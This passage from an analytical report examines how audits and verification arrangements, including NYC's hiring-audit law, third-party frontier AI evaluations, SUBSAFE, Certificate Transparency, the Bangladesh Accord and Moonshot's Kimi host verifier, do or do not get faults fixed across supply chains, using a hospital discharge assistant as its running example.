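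Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Suppose the software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives the women a ratio of 0.9, and there are another 50 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If those 50 were all women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and their ratio would be 0.6. If they were all women and all advanced, the ratio would be about 1.3.

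Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. Under the extreme assumption that all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants were instead distributed among the groups in the same way as the other applicants, 28% could have been. The second assumption is more realistic, but even under it the uncertainty is large enough to change the conclusion of many audits.

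The law places these duties on employers, but most of them lease the software from a vendor. According to *Null Compliance*, employers and their auditors typically can't see the product's training data or inner workings. The city can regulate an employer in New York but not a vendor based elsewhere. As in the hospital's chain, one company must get the audit, while another has much of the information and the power to fix the software.

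### The comptroller checks the enforcer

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but applicants can't complain about software they don't know about. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. The comptroller also said, in a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the department enforcing the law had trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing.

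The comptroller's staff also repeated some of the department's work, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026) reports that the department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 among the same companies. Langley works for a company in the bias audit business, which benefits from stricter enforcement.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. But when the comptroller's office followed up on its 2023 recommendations about city agencies' own use of AI, it found that the city had carried them out only in part (City & State, 2026).

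### What developers did about 179 significant findings

Nobody routinely makes such return visits for the most capable AI models. In November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues published the first results of a search for the public traces that a response would leave, in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* The Belfer Center is a research center at Harvard. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations from March 2023 to August 2026, and then narrowed down the findings:

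| Findings | Number | What they had to meet |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | A distinct finding about a frontier model |
| Adverse findings | 211 | An unfavorable test result about an identifiable model or developer, with a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks |
| Significant findings | 179 | Criteria for significant risk that the researchers had defined beforehand |
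| Significant findings without a specific public response | 154 | No response from the company that met the definition below |

A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the action publicly and explicitly credit the finding. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 significant findings (86%). Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

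Using the developers' own frameworks to identify hazards was sensible, because a company can't as easily dismiss those hazards as trivial. But deciding whether a response is "proportionate" still requires judgment, and other researchers might classify some responses differently.

### Can a company's silence hide a repair?

Developers gave documented responses to 25 of the significant findings, or 14%. A company that fixes a fault without announcing it, or announces the fix without naming the evaluator, counts as having given no specific response. The 14% therefore depends both on how often companies act and on how often they publicly credit the finding when they do, and it does not show that developers ignored the other 86%.

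The published figure is compatible with developers having acted on 80% of the findings and given public credit in about 17% of those cases, or having acted on only 20% and given credit in about 70%. It therefore can't be used to determine how often developers act on findings.

Developers can have ordinary reasons for not announcing that they fixed a problem an evaluator found. Evaluators often share their findings with a developer before publication, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) assumes they would, so the developer may fix the problem before the report appears. Announcing the fix can also help attackers see where to look, or give a customer evidence for a lawsuit. The same paper also describes an option under which the public wouldn't learn that an assessment had happened.

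Epic's sepsis model shows how hard it is to tell from public events whether a company responded to an audit. Epic released a better version the year after Michigan's critical study. If Epic didn't credit the study, the new version wouldn't count as a response under the Belfer definition. But the dates don't establish that the study caused the improvement, since Epic may already have been working on a new version.

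The count could also be too high, because a new safeguard that a company documents counts as a response even if nobody tests it. The safeguard may not work, or may stop working in the next version of the model. The Gujarat researchers avoided both problems by measuring pollution at the plants instead of counting the plants' announcements.

The 86% figure is evidence about the public record, and Casper and colleagues word their conclusion accordingly. The gap in that record is still a problem for customers. A hospital that reads about a serious fault in the model behind its assistant usually won't find a statement from the developer linking a specific repair to that fault. It then has to ask its vendor, which may not know either, or run its own test.

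### When a bad result costs more than a repair

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that an audit only produces information for others to act on and does not guarantee accountability. In Gujarat, the regulator could act on audit findings. About 10% of the plants that filed audits had lost their water or electricity supply at least once in the year before the trial, so plants had reason to take a credible bad report seriously.

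New York's law gave employers a reason to keep unfavorable audits private. The city did not require them to fix a low ratio, and publishing one could attract a lawsuit. Withholding the audit, or deciding that the law didn't apply, carried little risk because the department rarely found violations. A more accurate auditor would not have helped much, since an employer could still withhold the report and change nothing.

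Audits seem to change a company's behavior when it expects a bad result to cost it more than fixing the problem, and a missing or false result to cost even more. This explanation rests on one randomized trial and one city's experience, which differ in many other ways. But it fits the details of both, including that plants slightly over the pollution limit kept polluting even when auditors reported on them more honestly.

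A hospital could write these incentives into its contract with the vendor. If an audit found that the assistant had invented drugs, the hospital would switch it off on the affected wards and stop paying for it there until it passed a retest. If the vendor didn't deliver an audit by the agreed date, the hospital would treat the audit as failed. The hospital, not the vendor, would decide which wards and versions the audit covers. The vendor would then lose more by delaying an audit than by failing one and fixing the fault.

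### A record of responses

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a follow-up procedure for audits. The company documents what it did and why, and sends this to the auditor and to the body that oversees auditors. The auditor then retests the system in the settings where people use it and checks whether the repair caused new faults. When a finding concerns several companies, each receives the part relevant to its own system, without the others' confidential information.

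For the discharge assistant, one entry might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | On the version of March 3, six of 60 letters from the ward with scanned lists name a drug that isn't in the record |
| Who received it | The vendor and the hospital, on March 10 |
| Decision and reason | The vendor changes how the assistant reads scans; the hospital stops using it on that ward in the meantime |
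| Retest | On March 27, the auditor checks 60 new letters from that ward and 300 from other wards |
| Result | No invented drugs in either group |

The company should also be able to record that it disputes a finding or accepts the risk, as long as it gives a reason. Otherwise it would have to choose between making an unnecessary change and appearing to ignore the auditor. Most entries could stay confidential. The public would need only the number of serious findings, how many were confirmed fixed by a retest, how long the repairs took, and how many were still open.

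Records like these would settle most of the uncertainty in the Belfer Center's figure. If retests had confirmed repairs for 120 of the 154 findings that received no specific public response, the developers' main failing would be poor documentation. If retests had confirmed repairs for only 20, most of the warnings would have achieved very little.

The records still wouldn't show whether the evaluators caused the repairs, because a developer might have found the same faults itself. An experiment could estimate how many repairs the evaluators caused. Suppose an evaluator finds 100 minor faults that would harm no one if left for another three months. The evaluator reports a random 50 to the developer, retests all 100 after three months, and then reports the rest. If 35 of the reported faults and 15 of the unreported ones had disappeared, the reports would account for about 20 of those 35 repairs.

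## Arrangements that closed gaps of this kind

The US Navy has kept records like these for its submarines since the 1960s, when one of them sank with everyone aboard. Browser makers built their own arrangement after a security company was hacked, and clothing brands built theirs after a factory building collapsed. The AI company Moonshot built one after users complained that its model worked badly on other companies' servers. None of the four began as an experiment, so where failures became rarer afterward, something else may have been the cause.

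### What nobody had checked on Thresher

On April 10, 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. It had just spent nine months in a shipyard. The exact cause is still unknown. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's account, in which a pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then shorted the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute questions whether there was major flooding, because the crew of a nearby ship heard none, and suggests that smaller leaks made the submarine too heavy.

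On either account, the checks had failed before Thresher sailed. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. The shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, provided the testing did not delay the ship, and 14% were substandard. If the rest were similar, the submarine went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints. Houston (2020) adds in *USS Thresher* that a joint that failed the ultrasonic test did not need repair if it had passed a visual inspection and a test of the whole system. Nobody had tried emptying the ballast tanks at full force from the depth of the dive. The records were also so poor that the court of inquiry struggled to confirm that the yard had properly pressure-tested one of the seawater systems.

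The Navy created the SUBSAFE program within two months of losing the submarine USS Thresher in 1963. The program's only purposes are to keep the sea out and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Because the scope is narrow, engineers can identify the parts that matter for those two purposes and apply very strict rules to them.

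Every job inside the boundary has to produce evidence, such as a signed weld form, a pressure-test result or a record of where the metal came from. Without it, the Navy won't certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Three separate authorities then have to agree:

- **The program manager** gets the submarine built or repaired and answers for its cost and schedule.
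- **The technical authority** sets the requirements, and program managers cannot waive them without its approval.
- **The safety office** audits whether everyone has met the requirements.

Each can stop the certification until somebody resolves its objection. NASA (2002), which studied the program for lessons about spaceflight, noted that the managers of new submarines and the safety office report to different people at the top of the Navy. So a manager under pressure to deliver can't simply overrule the auditors.

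The program also covers changes made after certification. When workers open a certified system, they must record who authorized the job, what they did and how they tested it, and an independent person reviews these records before the job is closed. The Navy added periodic inspections in 1969, when it wanted to keep USS Queenfish at sea for an extra year before her overhaul. *SUBSAFE* (Lloyd, 2006) reports that the results of her inspection were surprisingly poor. A submarine that misses these inspections may not be allowed to dive.

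### Sixteen losses before, one after

The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It has since lost one, USS Scorpion, in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy has never lost a submarine certified under its SUBSAFE program. Scorpion was not certified, but the Navy thinks the program would not have saved her.

The comparison makes the program look better than the numbers justify. Lloyd's list of the 16 includes eight early submarines lost before 1940 and five lost during the Second World War. That leaves three from the 18 years before the program began: Cochino in 1949, Stickleback in 1958, and Thresher. Cochino sank after battery explosions and Stickleback after a collision, and SUBSAFE is not designed to prevent either. Only Thresher's loss was clearly the kind the program addresses, and one loss is far too few to estimate a rate, especially when that loss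 prompted the program.

The Navy also changed the submarines themselves. Houston lists welded joints in place of brazed ones, a new emergency system for emptying the ballast tanks, and hydraulic valves that quickly shut out seawater. These changes might have saved lives without any certification, although somebody still had to make sure that each submarine had sound welds and working valves.

Better evidence for SUBSAFE comes from the faults its own checks have found. In the mid-1980s, audits found discrepancies inside the boundary, and a senior review group concluded that years of success had made people complacent. Some had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy learned this from audits and incidents, without losing another submarine.

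A hospital could copy much of SUBSAFE for its discharge assistant without asking anyone's permission. The boundary could be the drug rule and everything that affects it. The manager who wants the assistant in use, the pharmacist who owns the rule and a safety officer who checks the test records would each be able to stop a launch. Getting evidence from the model developer would be harder, because one hospital has much less influence over a developer than the Navy has over its shipyards. The Navy orders, owns and operates its submarines, and shipyards that want the work have to produce the evidence. NASA summed up the Navy's position as "no certification, no submarine". Software also changes far more often than a submarine's pipes, so the review after each change would have to be mostly automatic.

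### DigiNotar and the certificates nobody could see

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate authority to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. A certificate authority is a company that checks who controls a site and signs a digital certificate for it. Browsers trust dozens of these authorities, and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011, a bank had no way to list all the certificates issued for its site.

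That summer, a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates. Somebody used one of them to impersonate Google and intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and did not warn the public. About seven weeks after that certificate was created, an Iranian user exposed it by reporting a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities Google used, a protection that very few other sites had.

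DigiNotar had passed its audits, and PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified it against the European standard for certificate authorities. After the attack, the security firm Fox-IT found critical servers without antivirus software, outdated software on the public web servers, and a network in which one login gave access to all the certificate servers. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt that September. Stricter auditors might have noticed the weak security, but they could not have told Google about a certificate that DigiNotar itself had overlooked.

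Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers proposed later that year, makes certificates public:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends it to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours.
3. The website presents the timestamps along with its certificate, and the browser rejects the certificate if there are too few.
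4. The site's owner, or a monitoring service, watches the logs for certificates that the owner did not request.

The logs are append-only, meaning their operators can add entries but can't secretly change or delete old ones. A log calculates a fingerprint of each certificate, called a hash. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, is left. For four certificates *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, with *H* as the hash function, the root is *H*(*H*(*H*(*a*), *H*(*b*)), *H*(*H*(*c*), *H*(*d*))).

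To prove that *c* is in the log, the operator provides only *H*(*d*) and the combined code for *a* and *b*. Anyone can then recalculate the root and compare it with the one the operator has signed. For *n* certificates, the proof needs about log₂ *n* codes, so 30 are enough for a billion. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people, which is one reason browsers require timestamps from more than one log.

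### What browsers did with the evidence

Chrome has required the timestamps for all new certificates since April 2018. Apple followed that October, and desktop Firefox did in 2025. Browser makers have used the logged certificates as evidence against several authorities, including one of the largest.

| Authority | What logged certificates helped to show | What browsers did |
|---|---|---|
| Symantec | It had issued certificates for Google's sites without Google's knowledge and, as later investigations found, many others without proper checks | Phased out trust in its certificates during 2018 |
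| WoSign and StartCom | WoSign had backdated certificates to avoid a ban on an outdated signing method | Stopped trusting new certificates from late 2016 |
| Entrust | More than 26,000 certificates lacked required information, and Entrust was slow to revoke them | Chrome stopped trusting new certificates in November 2024 |

In Symantec's case, Google found the first certificates within days of their creation in September 2015, whereas DigiNotar's took seven weeks to find. Chrome also used the logs to enforce its decision on Entrust. It judged a certificate's age by the log's timestamp instead of the date Entrust wrote on it, so backdating certificates, as WoSign had done, would not have worked.

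We cannot tell whether improper certificates became rarer, because nobody could count them before the logs existed. Browser makers and authorities also agreed on stricter rules in 2012, which may have prevented some. The evidence that detection improved is much stronger, because investigators could trace particular discoveries to particular log entries.

Somebody still has to read the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare sells its customers alerts about unauthorized certificates, but it did not notice these, which were in the public logs all along, until outsiders pointed them out in September 2025.

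AI companies could keep a similar log of fingerprints for every model version, host setting and set of instructions. The hospital's software could then refuse drafts from any configuration not in the log, and the pharmacist would learn of each change without relying on the vendor to announce it. The log could be public, since a fingerprint doesn't reveal the vendor's instructions or any patient's record.

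It would be less useful than the certificate logs in one respect. Google knows immediately whether it asked for a certificate, but a hospital that saw a new fingerprint would learn only that something had changed, and would have to rerun its test to find out whether the change mattered. There is also no equivalent of the browser makers, a handful of companies that can cut off any certificate authority for nearly everyone at once. The companies that sell hospitals records software might come closest, but some of them would be under examination themselves.

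### The Bangladesh Accord after Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza, an eight-story building near Dhaka that housed five clothing factories, collapsed on April 24, 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited at least two of the factories under a code of conduct backed by European brands, but the code covered working conditions, not the strength of the building. The building's owner had added floors without proper permits. When large cracks appeared the day before the collapse, a bank and shops on the lower floors closed, but the factories' managers ordered their workers back in. None of the brands had a duty to demand a structural inspection, though they could have done so.

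Within weeks, brands and global unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and it covered about 1,600 factories. Unlike the codes of conduct, it was a contract that the unions could enforce against the brands:

- Brands had to make their suppliers accept independent inspections and carry out the repairs.
- They had to agree on terms that made the repairs affordable for the factory.
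- They had to stop buying from a factory that refused.
- Unions could take a brand that broke its promises to binding arbitration.

The Accord's chief inspector published a report on each factory, with a repair plan and deadlines, and engineers returned to check the work. The unions used the arbitration clause against two brands. Both cases were settled, one for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs.

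By October 2014, inspectors had visited 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards. When the first agreement ended in 2018, the factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards from the initial inspections, and by 2020 more than 90%. These are the Accord's own figures, though its engineers checked the repairs on site. The percentage of hazards fixed is a poor measure of the remaining danger, because a blocked exit and a weak column each count as one, and the repairs that took longest included expensive ones such as fire alarms and structural work.

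It is unclear how much of this was due to the binding contract. North American brands, including Walmart and Gap, set up a separate program, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, that gave unions no comparable power to enforce it. The Alliance reported 93% of repairs complete when it closed at the end of 2018. Factories in the government's own program, which were not under the same pressure from buyers, had done far less. This suggests that the threat of losing orders mattered more than arbitration. But factories that sell to large Western brands also tend to be bigger and richer, so they might have repaired more anyway.

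Independent evaluations support parts of this account. Bossavie, Cho and Heath compared garment workers with workers in other industries, using national labor surveys, and found that working conditions in the garment industry improved after the collapse. Their comparison can't separate the effects of the Accord from those of the Alliance, the publicity or a rise in the minimum wage. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau 2024) reports a randomized trial run with the Alliance in 84 factories, in which the Alliance enforced a law requiring joint safety committees of workers and managers earlier in some factories than in others. The committees became more active, and safety measures improved slightly, with no sign of harm to wages or employment. This is good evidence that buyers can enforce a rule, but nobody has tested the Accord as a whole this way.

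The Accord's inspections did not include boilers in July 2017, when a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory the Accord covered, and killed 13 people. Every narrow program leaves some risks unaddressed. For example, a hospital's program for drug names would do nothing about a letter that leaves out an urgent follow-up appointment.

The Accord may be the most useful model for hospitals, because it shows how buyers who are weak individually can act together. Hospitals could jointly refuse to buy any discharge assistant without a published test on hospital records and a deadline for repairs, though they would need advice on competition law. They would still have less power than the brands did, because a clothing brand can move its orders to another factory more easily than a hospital can replace its records system. Repairs to a discharge assistant also don't last as long as factory repairs,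 because the next software update can undo them.

### Moonshot's test for hosts

Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so other companies can run them and sell access. Kimi K2's failure on vLLM was an extreme case of a wider problem. Users kept reporting to Moonshot that the model called tools unreliably, but they could not tell whether the model or the host was at fault. Moonshot responded in 2025 with a public test.

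Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and measures how often the tool calls are valid, meaning they match the format specified in the request. It also measures whether the model calls a tool when Moonshot's own service would. Suppose Moonshot's service calls a tool in 1,300 of the requests, a host calls one in 1,000, and 800 requests are in both groups. The similarity score is twice the overlap divided by the sum of both totals, or 1,600 / 2,300, about 70%.

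Even Moonshot's own service scores below 100% when the company tests it against its earlier answers, because the model is partly random. The service averages 84% for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 and 76% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a version that reasons before it answers. Moonshot therefore accepts scores above 80% for the first and above 73% for the second. The test can catch a badly configured host but would probably miss a slight decline.

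Seven hosts appear under the same name in both sets of results from November 15, 2025:

| Host | Valid calls, Kimi K2 | Valid calls, K2 Thinking | Similarity below Moonshot's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% | Neither |
| SiliconFlow | 99.8% | 99.0% | Neither |
| NovitaAI | 100% | 96.5% | K2 Thinking |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% | Neither |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.0% | K2 Thinking |
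| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% | Neither |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% | Neither |

A host's result on one model does not reliably predict its result on the next. DeepInfra made no invalid calls with Kimi K2 but about one in eight with K2 Thinking, while AtlasCloud did much better with K2 Thinking than with K2.

Among the low scores for Kimi K2, AtlasCloud, Together, Baseten and Volc all had between 27% and 28% invalid calls. Two popular open-source programs for hosting models, vLLM and SGLang, had 24% and 27% when Moonshot listed them separately. The four hosts may have run software of this kind without the component that stops the model from calling tools it doesn't have. If so, they shared one fault, and repairing the open-source software would help all of them.

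Checking only whether calls are valid can also mislead. Every call that Groq's service made was valid, but the service failed on similarity with a score of 70%. Nebius made only about half as many calls as Moonshot and scored 51%.

### Did the hosts get better?

The clearest improvement is in the software. After the engineer at vLLM used the test to find the faults, valid calls rose from 218 to about 1,000. Some of the faults were in the files of Moonshot, the company that wrote the test.

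There is less evidence about the hosts themselves. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* preserves some earlier scores, including about 49% for both Chutes and AtlasCloud, but Moonshot calculated those with a different formula, so they can't be compared with November's. A proper comparison would need the same test on the same model at two dates.

Evidence from another model suggests that hosts improve after a launch even without a test from the developer. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many hosts, tracked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b after its release on August 5, 2025. *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) reports that hosts' benchmark scores differed widely six days after the release, but that most were similar by September. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) records that Groq and Microsoft's Azure had raised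 their scores to 93.3% by mid-August, when Amazon's was still 80%. Publishing the scores may have sped up the improvement, but engineers were also still fixing the software for a new model. Such fixes probably also explain some of any improvement on Kimi models.

OpenRouter can take business away from a bad host, which Moonshot could not do in 2025. Clark announced that OpenRouter would test hosts soon after each new open model came out, tell them their results privately, remove those outside an acceptable range, and restore them once they had fixed the problem. By March 2026, the process was automatic. Oliva (2026) explains in *Auto Exacto* that OpenRouter rechecks hosts about every five minutes and moves unusually slow or inaccurate ones to the back of the line. The share of faulty tool calls fell from around 8% to around 1% for GLM-5 and GLM-4.7.

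These are the company's own figures, and they cover only the first days of the new system. They measure what customers received, so the drop came largely from sending requests to other hosts, and the bad hosts may not have improved. A hospital would still benefit, provided it is willing to let a marketplace choose who processes its patients' records.

### From a scoreboard to a condition of sale

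Moonshot has since widened its test. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with its Kimi K2.6 model, traced many of the complaints to hosts and users running the company's models with the wrong settings. The new version has six parts, including tests of images, long answers and programming. The first, which a host must pass before taking the others, checks that its service enforces the settings the model needs. This turns an assumption of use into an automatic check that doesn't depend on anyone reading the documentation. The full test takes about 15 hours on two servers. Moonshot promised a public leaderboard, but its announcement listed scores only for its own service.

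Selected hosts tested Kimi K3, a much larger model released in July 2026, on the new software while its weights were still private (vLLM, 2026). The vLLM team had persuaded Moonshot to announce the model first and publish it later, so that engineers had a fixed version to test. Baseten, one of the four hosts with many invalid calls in November, cited the verifier when describing how it checks a model before launch.

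Moonshot AI also has more power over hosts now. The Kimi K2 license required only that very large products display the model's name, as Willison (2026) notes. The K3 license requires any company that sells access to the model and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, unless the company gets the model through Moonshot or a certified partner. Moonshot could make passing the test a condition of these agreements. The license doesn't require any test, and it disclaims all warranties.

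The verifier is still a test run by an interested party. Moonshot sells access to its own models in competition with the hosts it grades. Its service is also the standard of comparison, so a host that corrects one of Moonshot's mistakes could lose points for differing from it. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* promotes the company's own service alongside the results. According to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026), Moonshot was also in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. If a deal is reached, Moonshot would earn money from some of the hosts it tests. Hosts have an interest in the scores too, and Novita AI's *Comparing Kimi K2 0905 API Providers* is an advertisement based on one.

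Moonshot published half of the requests along with its own answers, and anyone can use EvalScope, a testing tool, to run those 2,000 requests against any host. However, a host could tune its service to the published half. A large difference between its scores on the two halves would suggest this, but only Moonshot can calculate that difference.

The larger limit for a hospital is that the test doesn't measure whether the model's work is correct. A host that passes has shown that it runs the model much as Moonshot does, which is useful to know, but a perfectly formatted call can still look up the wrong drug, and the discharge letters can still be wrong.

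### Five features compared

The four arrangements have different strengths.

| Feature | SUBSAFE | Certificate Transparency | Bangladesh Accord | Kimi verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner of the whole | Yes, the Navy official who certifies the submarine | No; each browser maker decides whom to trust | Yes, the chief inspector, for fire and building safety | Only for the test; nobody owns the finished product |
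| Evidence that others can check | Signed records, open to separate Navy auditors | Logs that anyone can check | Inspection reports and repeat visits | Half of the requests, which anyone can rerun |
| Power to stop | Any of three authorities | Browser makers | Brands, which must stop buying | Moonshot's agreements with large hosts, so far without a public testing rule |
| Publication | Mostly internal | Complete | Reports and repair plans for each factory | Results for some models and dates |
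| Follow-up | Review after every repair, plus periodic inspections | Public incident reports, then loss of trust | Repeat inspections against deadlines | Further tests, without deadlines for repair |

SUBSAFE works with little publication, and Certificate Transparency works without a single owner, so an arrangement evidently doesn't need all five features. But the three older arrangements all combine evidence that somebody else can check with the power to stop a party that fails. The Gujarat trial also fits this pattern, because honest audits mattered most where the regulator was likely to act. Four or five cases can't prove a rule, especially since they are all well known partly because they worked.

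A named owner seems to matter most when the danger comes from a combination of parts. Thousands of strangers can share the work of checking certificates because each one can be judged by itself. With a submarine, somebody must be responsible for checking that the pipes, valves and air system work together. The discharge assistant is more like the submarine because its parts also have to work together.

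### Which gaps still have no proven remedy in AI

The five ways a check can go missing in the hospital's supply chain have had different amounts of success.

| Gap | What addressed it elsewhere | What there is in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tests the combination | SUBSAFE's certification and sea trials | The Kimi test, for a model on a host's software only |
| The system changes after testing | SUBSAFE's review after each repair; public logs, for new certificates | Repeated tests of hosts, which catch large changes |
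| An assumption of use is not passed on | Written agreements between companies, though a changed assumption still got lost on the 737 MAX | The Kimi check of host settings |
| Each party thinks another has checked | SUBSAFE's separate roles and required evidence | No arrangement with measured results |
| A fault is found but nobody has to fix it | The Accord's binding repairs | OpenRouter's diversion of traffic, which avoids a bad host without repairing it |

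In AI, tests like Moonshot's partly close the gap between a model's developer and its host. They can find a badly configured host cheaply, and the improvement on vLLM is good evidence that the results can lead to repairs. The tests work because a program can check each answer and the developer's own service provides something to compare it with.

For the rest of the chain, no arrangement has yet been shown to ensure that somebody tests the finished product on the deployer's own data, to pass on conditions that software can't check (such as a requirement for typed medication lists), or to stop each company from relying on a check that another never made. No AI arrangement has been shown to get faults repaired across several companies when no single company has to act. Contracts, logs and joint purchasing could all help, and the older cases are reasons to try them, but nobody has measured whether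 they reduce failures in AI products.

The repair gap may be the hardest to close because closing it requires power over another company. A hospital can appoint its own owner for the drug rule and start testing letters this week, but it can make the vendor fix the problems it finds only if the contract requires it or if enough other hospitals are prepared to stop buying.
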